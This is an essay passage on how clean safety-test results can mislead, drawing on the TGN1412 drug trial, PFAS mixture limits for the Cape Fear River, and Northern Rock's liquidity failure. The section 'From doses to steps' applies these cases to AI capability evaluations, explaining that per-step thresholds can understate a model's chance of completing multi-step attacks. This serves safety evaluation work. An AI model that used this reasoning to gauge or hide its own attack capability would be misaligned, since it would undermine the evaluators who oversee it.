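Fukushima's designers considered the right hazard but set the limit too low, an error that a larger safety margin could correct. Drug developers have long used large margins when they first give a new drug to people. In March 2006, a London trial of an antibody called TGN1412 began at one 500th of a dose that monkeys had tolerated. That margin was calculated from tests on animals that could not have the reaction the drug caused in people, and all six men who received the drug became critically ill.

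### How developers chose the first human dose

Developers usually started from the no-observed-adverse-effect level, the highest dose that caused no observed harm in animals. They converted it to a human equivalent dose, because small animals generally tolerate more of a drug per kilogram than large ones. They then divided by a safety factor, usually at least 10, in case people were more sensitive than the animals.

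TeGenero, the German company behind TGN1412, tested it on monkeys because the drug binds poorly to the rodent version of its target. *The calm after the cytokine storm* (St. Clair, 2008) reports that cynomolgus monkeys received either 5 or 50 mg/kg of body weight once a week for four weeks. Neither dose did visible harm, so TeGenero took 50 mg/kg as the no-harm dose. The standard conversion divides a monkey dose by about 3, which gives a human equivalent of roughly 16 mg/kg, and a safety factor of 10 would have allowed a first dose of 1.6 mg/kg. TeGenero chose 0.1 mg/kg, which was one 500th of the monkey dose and about one 160th of the human equivalent. The company planned to give later groups 0.5, 1 and 2 mg/kg.

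The starting dose was cautious by the standards of the method. But 50 mg/kg was the highest dose given to the monkeys, so the study did not show how much would harm them. If TeGenero had tested 100 mg/kg and the monkeys had tolerated that too, the same calculation would have allowed twice the dose for the volunteers.

### The trial of 13 March 2006

TGN1412 binds to CD28, a molecule on T cells. These white blood cells direct much of the immune response. A T cell normally becomes active when it recognises a foreign substance and receives a supporting signal through CD28. TGN1412 could activate T cells almost entirely through CD28, which removed a natural check. TeGenero hoped the drug would restore T cells in people with a form of leukaemia. In people with diseases such as rheumatoid arthritis, it was meant to multiply regulatory T cells, which restrain the immune system.

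Eight healthy men took part in the trial at a private research unit at Northwick Park Hospital. Six received the drug and two received salt water. *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody*, by Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues (2006), who treated the men in intensive care, describes what happened. Staff started the infusions at 8 a.m., ten minutes apart. Five of the six men who got the drug developed severe headaches 50 to 90 minutes after their infusions, and all six had back pain. Within an hour, the typical level of one cytokine, a chemical signal that immune cells use to drive inflammation, had risen from about 3 to 1,760 picograms per millilitre of blood. Doctors call this kind of reaction a cytokine storm.

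Blood pressure fell in all six men within five hours, and then their lungs and kidneys began to fail. One man needed a ventilator after 12 hours, and the unit moved the other five to intensive care at 16 hours. All six survived, but two needed intensive organ support for 8 and 16 days, and one lost fingers and toes.

### Why the monkeys gave no warning

The National Institute for Biological Standards and Control (NIBSC), a British government laboratory, tested the remaining drug and found it identical to the material in the earlier safety tests. According to NIBSC's *TGN1412 10 years on*, its scientists then added the drug to human blood cells in the ordinary way, and nothing happened. When they dried it onto a plastic plate with a hair dryer before adding the cells, it stimulated them more than the strongest chemical the laboratory used for comparison. Monkey blood cells did not react this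 way. Stebbings, Findlay, Edwards and colleagues (2007), in *"Cytokine storm" in the phase I trial of monoclonal antibody TGN1412*, concluded that such tests would have predicted the volunteers' reaction. They also found that the volunteers' dose was close to the one that stimulates human cells most.

Scientists at first suspected that monkeys had a slightly different CD28 molecule, and St. Clair repeats this explanation. But *Signaling Signatures and Functional Properties of Anti-Human CD28 Superagonistic Antibodies* (2008) reports that the outer part of the molecule, sequenced in 25 monkeys, was identical to the human one. The antibody also bound to monkey and human T cells about equally well, yet the monkey cells did not respond.

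In a later explanation, Tyrsin, Chuvpilo and colleagues (2016), most of whom worked for the drug's new owner, TheraMAB, trace the storm to effector memory T cells, which form after an infection and respond quickly to a later one. These cells carry CD28 in people but lose most of it in cynomolgus monkeys, so the antibody had little to act on in the monkeys.

A safety factor of 500 allows for people being up to 500 times more sensitive than monkeys to the same effect, but not for an effect that monkeys don't have at any dose. A larger factor would have been safer, but no one could have worked out from the monkey results how large it needed to be.

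Dividing the dose by 500 may also have reduced the drug's effect by much less than a factor of 500. In the simplest model of binding, a drug occupies a share C / (C + K) of its target molecules, where C is its concentration and K is the concentration that occupies half of them. If a high dose makes C a thousand times K, the drug occupies 99.9% of its targets. At a hundredth of that dose it still occupies 91%, and at a ten-thousandth it occupies 9%. These figures are illustrative, but they show how a dose with a large safety margin could still have been close to the most stimulating one.

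TheraMAB later revived the drug as TAB08. To plan a new trial, it tested the antibody on human blood cells that it had first cultured at high density, which restores their ability to respond. According to Tyrsin and colleagues, the trial began at 0.1 micrograms per kilogram, a thousandth of the 2006 dose, and rose to 7. The volunteers released no inflammatory cytokines, and at the highest doses they showed signs of the regulatory response that TeGenero had wanted. Even the top dose was only about 1/7,000 of the monkeys' no-harm dose. The 2006 trial's safety factor of 500 was too small, and a factor of 7,000 would apparently have been enough, but it took tests on human cells to show that.

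The old method works much better when animals share the reaction. *Determination of starting dose of the T cell-redirecting bispecific antibody ERY974* (2022) reports monkey tests of another antibody that activates T cells. The monkeys released no cytokines at 0.1 micrograms per kilogram, but showed a moderate increase in one cytokine at 1 and a large increase at 10. Because the no-harm dose reflected this reaction, it was a meaningful basis for a safety factor.

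### What the inquiries found

Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which had authorised the trial, also investigated what went wrong. Mayor's *Inquiry into adverse events in UK trial blames drug* reported the agency's preliminary findings that the trial had followed the agreed protocol and used the correct dose. The agency found no contamination or manufacturing fault. Its final report in May identified some departures from good clinical practice but, according to BioWorld, still attributed the reactions to "an unexpected biological effect". Attarwala's *TGN1412* (2010) lists inadequate medical records, a doctor without suitable qualifications and a failure to arrange early medical cover among the faults.

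Following the protocol did not protect the volunteers, because the approved plan allowed staff to dose them ten minutes apart.

The MHRA also stated that the reaction was "not predicted from apparently adequate pre-clinical testing", as quoted in AnimalResearch.info's *Investigations into adverse incidents during clinical trials of TGN1412*. This wording leaves open whether anyone could have predicted the reaction. Pharmafile's *Learning from Northwick Park* points out that some commentators called the effect unpredictable, whereas the official reports called it only unpredicted. The health secretary set up an independent expert group under Gordon Duff, a professor of molecular medicine. According to Science Business' *New approaches needed to make sure Phase I trials are safe*, the group found no evidence that anything other than the antibody's effect on its intended target had caused the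 cytokine storm. Its final report made 22 recommendations.

St. Clair argues that the harm might have been anticipated from what the drug was designed to do, and that a drug with such a powerful and novel action required a much lower first dose. There were also more specific warnings. Attarwala notes that three other antibodies had caused similar reactions in small numbers of patients. The monkeys had shown modest rises in some cytokines, but no symptoms. And a study of mice with human immune cells had found that an antibody of this kind rapidly depleted their T cells, but it was published only after the trial.

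Some of this is easier to see in hindsight. A small rise in cytokines in a healthy monkey would not have alarmed everyone, and nobody could have used an unpublished study they had not heard of. The severity of the reaction may also have been hard to foresee, but the type of reaction was not. TeGenero knew before the trial that its drug bypassed a natural check on T cells. In its briefing document for investigators, the company discussed a cytokine storm and, according to St. Clair, judged the risk relatively low because of the monkey results.

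This makes TGN1412 a poor example of an unlisted hazard, because the company had named the hazard and looked for it, but used a test that could not detect it. The case is better evidence for step 3 of the argument about false reassurance, in which people read too much into a clean result. The briefing document contains almost exactly this error, although about one hazard rather than safety overall.

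The evidence that the monkey results then made people careless is weaker. The men did not receive steroids, which suppress inflammation, until more than five hours after their infusions. That suggests staff had not prepared for a cytokine storm, but doctors might have been slow to recognise such an unfamiliar illness anyway. The ten-minute gap between infusions may have been due as much to convenience as to confidence in the monkey results.

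### Starting from the smallest expected effect

The Duff group endorsed a different way to choose the first dose, which an industry task force had also proposed. Developers estimate the minimal anticipated biological effect level, or MABEL, which is the lowest dose they expect to have any measurable effect in people. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017) describes the method. Researchers expose human and animal cells to the drug at different concentrations, measure how much of the target it occupies and how the cells respond, and combine this with results from live animals. They then calculate a human dose and may divide it by a safety factor, for example if the drug is very novel or its effects increase steeply with dose.

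With this method, the effect a developer wants is itself a reason for caution, which is an advantage. TeGenero already knew that TGN1412 made T cells from healthy donors multiply. A first dose chosen to produce very little of this effect would probably have been far below 0.1 milligrams per kilogram, even if no one had thought about cytokine storms.

The new method has not completely replaced the old one. Under the European guideline, developers can still use the no-harm dose as a benchmark if it was measured in suitable animals, and can choose their starting point according to how uncertain they are. For healthy volunteers, though, the guideline normally calls for a first dose below the one that would produce the drug's intended effect.

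Very low starting doses have drawbacks. According to the guideline, a very dilute drug can stick to the walls of its container or tubing, so a volunteer may receive less than planned. Trials also take longer to reach a useful dose. Getting from 0.1 micrograms per kilogram to the 2006 starting dose takes about ten doublings. A patient with advanced cancer might not have time for that, and the guideline states that a very low first dose may be inappropriate for some patients.

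Industry could reasonably object to imposing such delays on every drug. PharmaTimes' *UK report recommends greater caution at Phase I* reported that Colin Dollery, who co-chaired the task force, said tens of thousands of these trials had taken place without a major incident. The task force wanted clearer guidance rather than a radical overhaul, and a rule requiring more caution for more uncertain drugs seems a fair response.

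The method also depends on choosing a test that shows the effect. When NIBSC added TGN1412 to blood cells in the ordinary way, the cells did not react, and a developer relying on that test alone would have seen no reason to start at a lower dose. NIBSC calls the discovery with the hair dryer serendipitous. Testing on human cells instead of monkeys improves the chance of seeing a human reaction, but someone still has to decide which cells to use, how to present the drug and what to measure.

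### Dosing one volunteer first

Staggered dosing requires much less foresight. Under the European guideline, one volunteer normally receives the drug before the rest of the group. If the trial uses a placebo, another volunteer can receive it at the same time. Staff then wait, review the results and continue only if no stopping rule applies. In a trial with healthy volunteers, dosing stops after one serious reaction that the drug may have caused.

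At Northwick Park, staff started the eight infusions over 70 minutes. The earliest headache came 50 minutes after infusion. Even if that man had been the first of the eight, staff would have been starting the sixth infusion by then. A one-day gap would have let them see the full cytokine storm in one man before giving the drug to anyone else. St. Clair concludes that a longer gap would have spared the other five men who received the drug.

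Staggering the doses would have worked without anyone understanding CD28 or doubting the monkey data. The first man would still have become critically ill, so staggering complements a low first dose but doesn't replace it. It also adds a waiting period to each group, and developers have to decide how long to wait without knowing what reaction to expect.

Staggering doses works best when a reaction is fast and affects nearly everyone, as happened with TGN1412. If a drug seriously harms one person in ten, the first volunteer has a 90% chance of escaping that harm.

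Slow reactions are even harder to guard against. Attarwala describes a trial of fialuridine, a hepatitis B drug, in which animals had tolerated a hundred times the human dose. An earlier pilot study had treated 43 patients for two or four weeks and found no sign of liver damage on initial examination. In the thirteenth week of the next trial, one patient suddenly developed liver failure. Researchers stopped the drug for everyone, but seven more patients became severely ill and five people died. Waiting a day or a week after the first patient's dose before treating the others would not have helped them. Testing one new drug in a few healthy people also reveals little about the harm several substances might do together.

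## Chemical mixtures in which every ingredient is below its limit

Toxicologists have mostly studied chemicals one at a time. According to a 1994 estimate, more than 95% of their research resources went to single chemicals. Regulators have usually set limits the same way, applying a safety margin to the no-harm dose of each substance. But people take in many substances at once, and a mixture can have an effect even if each ingredient is too dilute to have one alone. Chemists can measure this effect, which is the simplest form of combination risk.

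### Eight chemicals at concentrations with no visible effect

Silva, Rajapakse and Kortenkamp (2002), in *Something from "nothing"*, tested eight substances that weakly imitate the hormone oestrogen, including bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics, and genistein, which occurs in soya. They tested the substances on yeast cells carrying the human oestrogen receptor, the protein through which the hormone acts. When a substance activates the receptor, the yeast makes an enzyme that changes the colour of a dye, and a stronger colour means a stronger effect.

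The team first tested each chemical alone to find its no-observed-effect concentration, the highest concentration at which treated yeast looked no different from untreated yeast. They then combined all eight, using less of the more potent ones so that no single chemical would dominate. With each chemical at half its no-observed-effect concentration, the mixture produced up to 40% of the largest response oestrogen can cause.

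The chemicals produced this result because they all act on the same receptor, so their doses add up. The yeast responds to eight small doses of different chemicals much as it would to one large dose of any of them, which is called dose addition. Each chemical was at half its no-effect concentration, so the mixture was equivalent to about four times the no-effect concentration of a single chemical. Each was also below the concentration that would produce 1% of the maximum response, so adding up the separate effects would predict a response of less than 8%, which is too small to explain the result.

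How much this matters depends on the shape of the dose-response curve. Suppose one dose of a chemical produces 1% of the maximum response. If the response to small doses rises with the square of the dose and then levels off, eight times the dose produces about 39%. If it rises in simple proportion and then levels off, eight times the dose produces less than 8%, and the mixture's effect would not be surprising. A dose with "no observed effect" can therefore lie just below the steep part of the curve, where the effect is too small for the test to detect.

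The same thing happens in live animals as in yeast cells. *Accurate Prediction of the Response of Freshwater Fish to a Mixture* reports an experiment with five oestrogenic chemicals in minnows. At concentrations that had no effect singly, the chemicals together produced more than 50% of the maximum response. The researchers had predicted the effects of the mixture from tests of the separate chemicals more than a year earlier. Both experiments used concentrations that may be high compared with what people encounter, so they show that individually ineffective doses can combine, but not that this happens at the levels people are normally exposed to.

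### The hazard index

Regulators turn dose addition into a simple check called the hazard index. For each substance they divide the exposure by its limit, and then they add the results:

Hazard index = (exposure 1 ÷ limit 1) + (exposure 2 ÷ limit 2) + … + (exposure n ÷ limit n)

If a water sample contains eight substances, each at 25% of its limit, the index is 8 × 0.25, or 2. Each substance would pass its own test, but the mixture is at twice the level that the regulator would accept from any one of them alone.

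The limits include safety margins, and an index of 2 means that the mixture has used up more of the margin than the regulator intended. It does not mean that people will fall ill or that the risk has doubled, because the combined exposure may still be well below the level that does harm.

The sum is valid only if the substances contribute to the same kind of harm. If they act through unrelated mechanisms, toxicologists use a calculation called independent action instead. They multiply the chances of escaping each effect and subtract the result from one. Eight independent effects of 1% then give a combined effect of 1 − 0.99⁸, or 7.7%. Silva and colleagues tried this method on their mixture, and it clearly underestimated the response. For chemicals that do act independently, the hazard index would overstate the mixture's harm.

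Substances can also counteract or amplify one another. In trout, a mixture of natural oestrogen and the pesticide methoxychlor had less effect than dose addition predicted. In rats, a mixture of 18 pollutants that lower a thyroid hormone had more effect than predicted, and worked at between a third and a half of the predicted dose. Some substances have no effect of their own but change the response to another, which cannot be predicted by adding up individual results.

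Large amplification seems to be uncommon among chemicals that act alike. A 1996 paper reported very large amplification between pairs of oestrogenic pesticides, but its authors withdrew it after other laboratories could not reproduce the result. *Additive Mixture Effects of Estrogenic Chemicals in Human Cell-Based Assays* (Evans, Scholze and Kortenkamp, 2012), which tested mixtures of up to 17 chemicals, describes the departures from dose addition in earlier studies as small. Simple addition is a good default for such chemicals, and knowing which chemicals are in the mixture is the harder problem.

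### GenX in the Cape Fear River

In June 2017 the *StarNews*, a newspaper in Wilmington, North Carolina, reported that the city's drinking water contained GenX, a chemical used to make nonstick coatings. It came from a Chemours factory about 100 miles up the Cape Fear River. GenX is one of a large family of durable fluorine compounds called PFAS. The industry introduced it in 2009 to replace PFOA, another PFAS, which had become notorious. Lerner (2017), in *New Teflon Toxin Found in North Carolina Drinking Water*, reported that GenX in the local utility's water averaged 631 parts per trillion and that about 250,000 people depended on that stretch of river.

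The Cape Fear Public Utility Authority, which supplies about 200,000 people, at first insisted that its water met all standards, according to the PFAS Project's *Is my water safe?* (2018). WWAY's *Water systems respond to report of toxin in area water supply* quotes a neighbouring utility in Brunswick County as saying that its water "meets all EPA and state standards regarding water quality". Both statements could be true because neither the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) nor the state had a standard for GenX.

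A routine test would not have found the new compounds in the Cape Fear, because laboratories normally look for listed substances by comparing the signal from a water sample with the signal from a pure sample of each one. Chemists found them by non-targeted analysis, which starts from the water instead of a list. They used a mass spectrometer, an instrument that measures the masses of molecules very precisely, and examined signals that matched no substance they knew. Fluorine atoms weigh slightly less than a whole number of mass units, so molecules with many of them stand out. Members of the same family of these molecules also tend to differ by a fixed amount, the mass of one carbon and two fluorine atoms. Comparing water from different points along the river showed the chemists where the unfamiliar signals began.

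Without a pure sample for comparison, chemists using this method can often tell that a compound is present but not how much of it there is. They also cannot tell from its mass whether it is toxic. In this river, the chemists searched for fluorine compounds because they had reason to suspect them, though nobody had to name the specific compounds beforehand.

After finding GenX, the state still had to decide how much was too much. Its health department judged the risk to be low in a statement published by WHQR (2017). The department compared the average of 631 parts per trillion with a level of concern of 70,909, a ratio of less than 0.01. A month later North Carolina DEQ, the state's environment department, announced a revised health goal of 140, which put the same water at 4.5 times the goal. The water would have been at 63 times the federal limit of 10 set in 2024. A hazard index that used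 70,909 as the limit for GenX would have been reassuring and badly wrong, even if the state had carefully added up the other chemicals.

GenX made up only about 12% of the fluorine compounds that the Cape Fear Public Utility Authority (2018) had measured in its river water, and many others made up the rest. Sorg (2026) reports in *EPA Won't Tell North Carolina What It Knows About a Chemical* that another compound, PFMOAA, is contaminating drinking water for a quarter of a million people and that the EPA has not given the state the information it requested.

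### Did the standards make the utility careless?

The two utilities' statements are good evidence that people use a clean result to answer a broader question than the tests addressed. Residents wanted to know whether the water was safe, and the utilities told them that it complied. But a press statement shows what an organisation wanted the public to conclude, and its engineers may have known better. The 2016 scientific paper that reported the GenX measurements lists some of the utility's own staff as authors (author list reproduced by the UNC School of Government, 2018), so some people inside the organisation had the information before it became a public problem.

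There is also some evidence that the list of regulated chemicals influences what utilities build. In PBS's *How an unregulated chemical entered a North Carolina community's drinking water*, Jim Flechtner, who ran the utility, explained why its newly upgraded treatment plant did not remove GenX: "When you design a plant, you design it to meet those standards." It is less clear that the list made the utility build less than it would have without one. Filters for fluorine compounds cost money, and with no standards at all, the utility might have found it even harder to justify them to its customers.

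By 2018 GenX levels had fallen below the state's goal, but many residents still refused to drink the tap water. A clean result reassures people only while they trust the list of chemicals being checked, and these residents had just learned that the list was incomplete.

### The American rule on mixtures

In April 2024 the EPA set its first national limits for PFAS in drinking water. The limits are 4 parts per trillion each for PFOA and PFOS, and 10 each for GenX, PFHxS and PFNA. The EPA also set a hazard index limit of 1 for mixtures of two or more of GenX, PFHxS, PFNA and PFBS, citing "dose additive health concerns" (EPA, 2024). PFBS has no limit of its own, so the index is the only part of the rule that covers it.

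The EPA's *Per- and Polyfluoroalkyl Substances Hazard Index* (2024) works through an example in which every compound is comfortably below its own reference level:

| Compound | Measured (parts per trillion) | Reference level | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenX | 5.5 | 10 | 0.55 |
| PFBS | 20 | 2,000 | 0.01 |
| PFNA | 4.1 | 10 | 0.41 |
| PFHxS | 4.2 | 10 | 0.42 |
| Hazard index | | | 1.39 |

This water does not break the rule, because its average index of 1.34 rounds to 1. Utilities average the index over four quarters and round the result to one digit, so in practice a violation starts at 1.5.

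The rule also leaves out some small exposures that a hazard index is supposed to capture. When utilities calculate compliance, they count any reading below a set level as zero, because laboratories cannot measure such small amounts reliably. For GenX that level is 5 parts per trillion, half the limit. In another of the EPA's examples, the official index is 0.42, but including the two readings that count as zero would make it 0.97. The agency does require utilities to use all readings when they work out how often to test.

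The mixture rule also covers only a fixed list of four compounds. It excludes PFOA and PFOS, which have separate limits, and PFMOAA. A utility can therefore pass the mixture test without knowing the combined effect of everything in its water.

In May 2026 the EPA proposed to withdraw the index and the individual limits for GenX, PFHxS and PFNA. In *Rescission of Regulatory Determinations and Removal of Related Provisions for Four PFAS* (2026), the agency says the law required it to finish deciding whether to regulate these compounds before it proposed limits for them. In 2023 it had proposed both at once. It did not declare the compounds harmless. Jones (2026), in *EPA Rollback Plan for PFAS Drinking Water Standards*, notes that the proposal was still not final on 21 November 2026. A federal appeals court heard a challenge to the 2024 rule in September, according to the Harvard Environmental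 and Energy Law Program's *PFAS in Drinking Water*. The mixture rule has not been withdrawn, but utilities do not have to comply with the limit until April 2029.

The Cape Fear utility once answered questions about GenX by pointing to existing standards, but it now wants to keep the EPA's standard for GenX. WWAY's *CFPUA opposes EPA plan to roll back PFAS drinking water standards* (2026) reports the utility's argument that withdrawal would weaken health protection and create uncertainty for utilities.

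American law has a procedure for adding chemicals to the list. Every five years, the EPA must publish a list of candidates and decide whether to regulate at least five of them. PFOA and PFOS became candidates in 2009, and utilities have until 2029 to meet the resulting limits. The process can therefore take 20 years even for a hazard that the regulator has already identified.

### From doses to steps

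Chemical doses add up because one substance can stand in for another, but AI abilities are seldom so interchangeable. A model that writes excellent malicious code still fails if it cannot get the code into the target's network. Successive steps of one task often require different abilities, so the chance of completing the task is the product of the chances of completing each step.

Suppose an attack has five steps, and a developer has set a threshold of 90% success on each. An older model succeeds at each step 60% of the time and a newer one 80% of the time, so neither reaches any threshold. If the steps are independent, the older model completes the whole attack 0.6⁵ of the time, or about 8%, and the newer one 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Success on the whole attack roughly quadrupled when each step's score rose by a third.

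A hazard index would be a poor guide here. If the developer divided each score by its threshold and added the results, the index would rise only from 3.3 to 4.4. It would also be 2.2 for a model that was perfect at two steps and incapable of the other three, even though that model could never complete the attack.

Testing steps separately is useful when an attack requires every step, because the success rates multiply. A chemical mixture can have a greater effect than any of its ingredients, but a model cannot complete the whole attack more often than it completes the hardest step. If a developer can show that a model cannot perform one essential step, the developer has ruled out that model carrying out the attack alone. A human accomplice might still supply the missing step, or several agents might divide the work.

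Two of the assumptions in the example matter a good deal. If the model tends to succeed at all five steps on the same occasions, the newer model's overall success could be as high as 80%. And if the model can tell that a step has failed and try again, its chances improve sharply. The table assumes that the steps, and any second attempts, are independent:

| Success at each step on one attempt | Whole task, one attempt per step | Whole task, up to two attempts per step |
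|---|---|---|
| 60% | 8% | 42% |
| 80% | 33% | 82% |
| 90% | 59% | 95% |

A developer might respond by lowering the threshold. To keep success on the five-step attack below 10% with one attempt at each step, it would have to keep the success rate on each step below about 63%. For a ten-step attack, the limit would be about 79%. The right threshold for an ability therefore depends on the task it will be part of, so a developer cannot determine it by testing the ability alone.

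The better response is to test whole tasks. If the developer gives the newer model the complete attack in a realistic setting, it will measure a success rate near 33%, or higher if retries help, without having to know how the steps interact. Toxicologists can likewise test a complete mixture as if it were a single substance, which detects amplification and counteraction that their formulas would miss. But the result applies only to the mixture they tested, and a small change in composition may change its effects considerably.

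Whole-task tests have the same limitation, because someone must first think of the task. Twenty abilities can form 15,504 different groups of five, even ignoring the order of the steps, and a developer can build realistic tests for very few of them. Open-ended red teaming, in which testers look for new kinds of harm, widens the search but still depends on what the testers try. A mass spectrometer can detect a molecule that nobody has named, but AI developers have no equivalent for dangerous combinations of abilities, which show up in a test only if the task requires them.

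## Northern Rock, a bank that met its capital rule and ran out of cash

Bank regulators have added tests to their list several times, often after a failure, so their experience helps show how much a longer list can do. Mayes and Wood write in *Lessons from the Northern Rock Episode* that regulators concentrated on capital for about twenty years before 2007. Northern Rock, a British mortgage lender, had more capital than the rules required when it ran out of ways to pay its debts.

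### Capital and liquidity

A bank's capital is what it owns minus what it owes. Liquidity is its ability to make payments on time. A bank that owns £52 billion of mortgages and £8 billion of cash and owes £57 billion, for example, has £3 billion of capital. If defaults cut the value of the mortgages by £3 billion, the capital is gone and any further loss falls on the people who lent the bank money.

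Now suppose that every borrower pays on time, but £10 billion of the bank's own debts fall due this month and its lenders refuse to renew them. The bank has only £8 billion in cash. It cannot make its customers repay 25-year mortgages early, and it would struggle to sell the mortgages in a week at a fair price. It is £2 billion short even though it owns more than it owes.

The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors, agreed the first international capital rule in 1988. It required capital of at least 8% of a bank's risk-weighted assets, a total that counts risky loans more heavily than safe ones. Mortgages generally counted at 50% of their value and cash at zero. The imaginary bank therefore has £26 billion of risk-weighted assets and a capital ratio of 3 ÷ 26, or 11.5%, well above the minimum. The ratio would be the same whether the bank had borrowed its money for ten years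 or overnight, because the formula leaves out when debts fall due.

A revised agreement, Basel II, let banks calculate their own risk weights if their supervisor approved the method. Northern Rock's chief executive, Adam Applegarth, said this approval cut the weight on the bank's residential mortgages from 50% to 15%. The same change would raise the imaginary bank's capital ratio from 11.5% to 38% without giving it any more cash.

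Britain did have a separate liquidity rule. Since 1996, it had required banks like Northern Rock to hold enough liquid assets to survive the first week of a crisis, which would give the authorities time to respond. Liquidity was therefore a listed hazard, but the rule suited only a short crisis. Northern Rock had coped well when markets seized up for some days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, according to its chairman, Matt Ridley, but in 2007 markets stayed shut for months.

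### The bank's last summer

Northern Rock had grown rapidly over ten years to become Britain's fifth-largest mortgage provider, with more than £100 billion of assets, according to the National Audit Office's *The nationalisation of Northern Rock* (2009). Its retail deposits did not keep pace, falling from 63% of its funding at the end of 1997 to 22% at the end of 2006. It borrowed most of the rest from banks and investors in wholesale markets, often through securitisation (packaging mortgages into bonds and selling them). It sold these bonds in a few large batches each year and planned to sell £5 billion of them on 17 September 2007.

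On 29 June the Financial Services Authority (FSA), which supervised British banks, told Northern Rock that it had approved the bank's new capital method. On 25 July the bank announced that it would raise its interim dividend by 30.3%, because it now expected to have surplus capital for the next three to four years.

On 9 August, as losses on American mortgages caused alarm, the markets where Northern Rock raised money effectively closed. The bank warned the FSA on 13 August that it would be in difficulty if they stayed closed. It looked for a buyer without success, and by 10 September it needed help from the Bank of England.

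The BBC broke the news of the support for Northern Rock at 8.30 p.m. on Thursday 13 September, according to the *Select Committee on Treasury Fifth Report*, which a committee of MPs published in January 2008. The authorities announced the support at 7 a.m. the next day. Queues formed outside branches, and later the bank's website collapsed. It was the first run on a British bank's retail deposits since Victorian times.

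The official announcement included the FSA's judgement that Northern Rock was solvent and "exceeds its regulatory capital requirement". This did little to calm savers, who wanted to know whether they could get their money out. Deposit insurance then covered only the first £2,000 in full. Savers withdrew £4.6 billion over a few days according to Bdaily (2009), or more than £2 billion according to an earlier newspaper account. The run slowed only after the government promised on 17 September to guarantee the bank's deposits. The government nationalised the bank in February 2008. The withdrawals worsened the cash shortage but did not cause it, since Northern Rock had asked for help after its professional lenders stopped lending.

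### What the directors had tested

The Independent's *Rock chiefs say they were victims of circumstance* reports that Applegarth told MPs the bank had tested itself against a 40% fall in house prices, but not against global markets freezing overnight, which it had "deemed implausible". Derek Wanless, one of the directors, said the board had approved 20 scenarios, 15 involving liquidity and two involving particular trouble with securitisation. None of the scenarios had all the bank's funding markets closing together and staying closed.

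This is a combination risk, in which the bank could survive the closure of one market by turning to the others. Applegarth used that reasoning to defend the bank's small emergency credit lines. Countrywide, an American mortgage lender, had paid for larger ones and drew $11.5 billion from them in August 2007, but Applegarth argued that Northern Rock needed less because it had more varied sources of money.

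Varied funding sources help only if they fail separately. Suppose a bank raises money in three markets, each with a 5% chance of closing in a given year. If they close independently, the chance of losing all three is 0.05³, or one in 8,000. If the same panic closes all three, the chance is one in 20.

The directors also thought that good mortgages would be easy to finance even when investors became nervous. Northern Rock's borrowers were behind on their payments at less than half the industry's average rate. The directors' inference resembles OpenAI's tripwire claim, since both treat a good result on a measured risk as evidence about a different risk. The directors' inference was reasonable in ordinary times, because lenders do prefer sound banks. But in August 2007 investors shunned mortgage bonds, even those backed by good loans, so the quality of the bank's mortgages was weak evidence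 of whether it could raise money.

### Did the capital approval make anyone careless?

The dividend is the best evidence that it did. Applegarth explained that the bank could pay shareholders more because the approval meant it needed less capital. This documented decision followed from a favourable test result and came when the FSA was already worried about liquidity. But the bank cancelled the dividend after the run, and it would have cost only about £59 million, compared with government support that eventually included £28 billion of loans. The dividend shows that managers were willing to run the bank with less capital once the rules allowed it, but not that the approval led them to neglect liquidity.

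The managers made their riskiest decisions before the approval. By Applegarth's account, the bank had been growing by roughly 20% a year for 17 years. In the first half of 2007, almost entirely before the approval, it increased its lending by another £10.7 billion. The application had taken two and a half years, so managers may have been counting on its success, but the rapid growth began long before they applied.

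The directors had also heard warnings. In April 2007 the Bank of England warned that banks' growing use of wholesale funding was a risk if markets became less liquid, and the FSA expressed similar views. Emirates 24/7 notes that the bank's share price had been falling steeply since February and that the bank issued a profit warning in June. Ridley said the official warnings had influenced the board, which made some effort to find more savers and sell some of its other loans but still let mortgage lending grow. The Treasury Committee called the business model reckless and held the directors principally responsible.

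The FSA knew that its approval had not settled whether the bank's liquidity was adequate. In May it reviewed the bank's stress tests as part of the same approval programme, and in July it told the bank that it was unhappy with them. Hector Sants, the FSA's chief executive, said it had asked for further liquidity tests, but Applegarth remembered a request mainly about credit losses. Either way, at least some supervisors did not assume that a bank with enough capital was safe.

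The FSA had been supervising Northern Rock poorly for some time. The CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA* (2008) reports that in February 2006, sixteen months before the capital approval, a panel extended the interval between major reviews of the bank from two years to three. The panel had no serious financial analysis to consider because FSA procedures did not require any. Until June 2006, the bank was supervised by a department that mainly handled insurance companies.

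*The blame game* (Moore, 2008) gives figures from the FSA's internal audit that allow a rough comparison between banks. Supervisors held eight meetings with Northern Rock between January 2005 and 9 August 2007. Seven were in 2007, when the five largest retail banks had an average of 43 each. Bigger banks would be expected to get more attention, but the auditors also found that Northern Rock's supervision was at the extreme end among the firms they examined. The other banks faced the same international capital rules, so the rules alone cannot explain why the FSA watched Northern Rock so little.

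Lack of time is a better explanation. The CFO lists work on Basel II, along with several large takeovers, among the things that kept the supervising division busy. Pollock (2008), in *FSA's many failings*, reports that the auditors worried that priorities and staffing had "squeezed out" basic work on risks such as liquidity. Mayes and Wood suggest that adopting Basel II may have drawn attention away from fundamentals. The capital rules may therefore have done harm simply by taking up supervisors' time. A supervisor who completely distrusted the capital ratio could still have lacked the time to examine liquidity. More staff would help with that problem, but explaining the limits of a clean result would not.

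Pollock notes that the FSA assumed the Bank of England would never let a bank run out of cash in a crisis. This assumption may also have given false reassurance, because it would have made liquidity seem less urgent whatever the capital rules required.

Without the approval of June 2007, Northern Rock would probably not have raised its dividend so much, but its managers and supervisors would otherwise have acted in much the same way. The FSA's auditors mostly found overstretched people who did not follow their own procedures, whereas the Kemeny Commission found a nuclear industry that equated compliance with safety. Willem Buiter, an economist who gave evidence to MPs, said the FSA focused more on capital and solvency than on liquidity. Two decades of emphasis on capital may have encouraged that habit, but this is harder to judge because nobody can observe how supervisors would have worked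 under different rules.

It is also unclear whether more careful supervision would have saved the bank. The Financial Services Authority said in March 2008 that acceptable supervision would not necessarily have changed the outcome. The regulator had an interest in saying so, because the mistakes were its own, but by August 2007 the bank had little time left to replace so much short-term borrowing.

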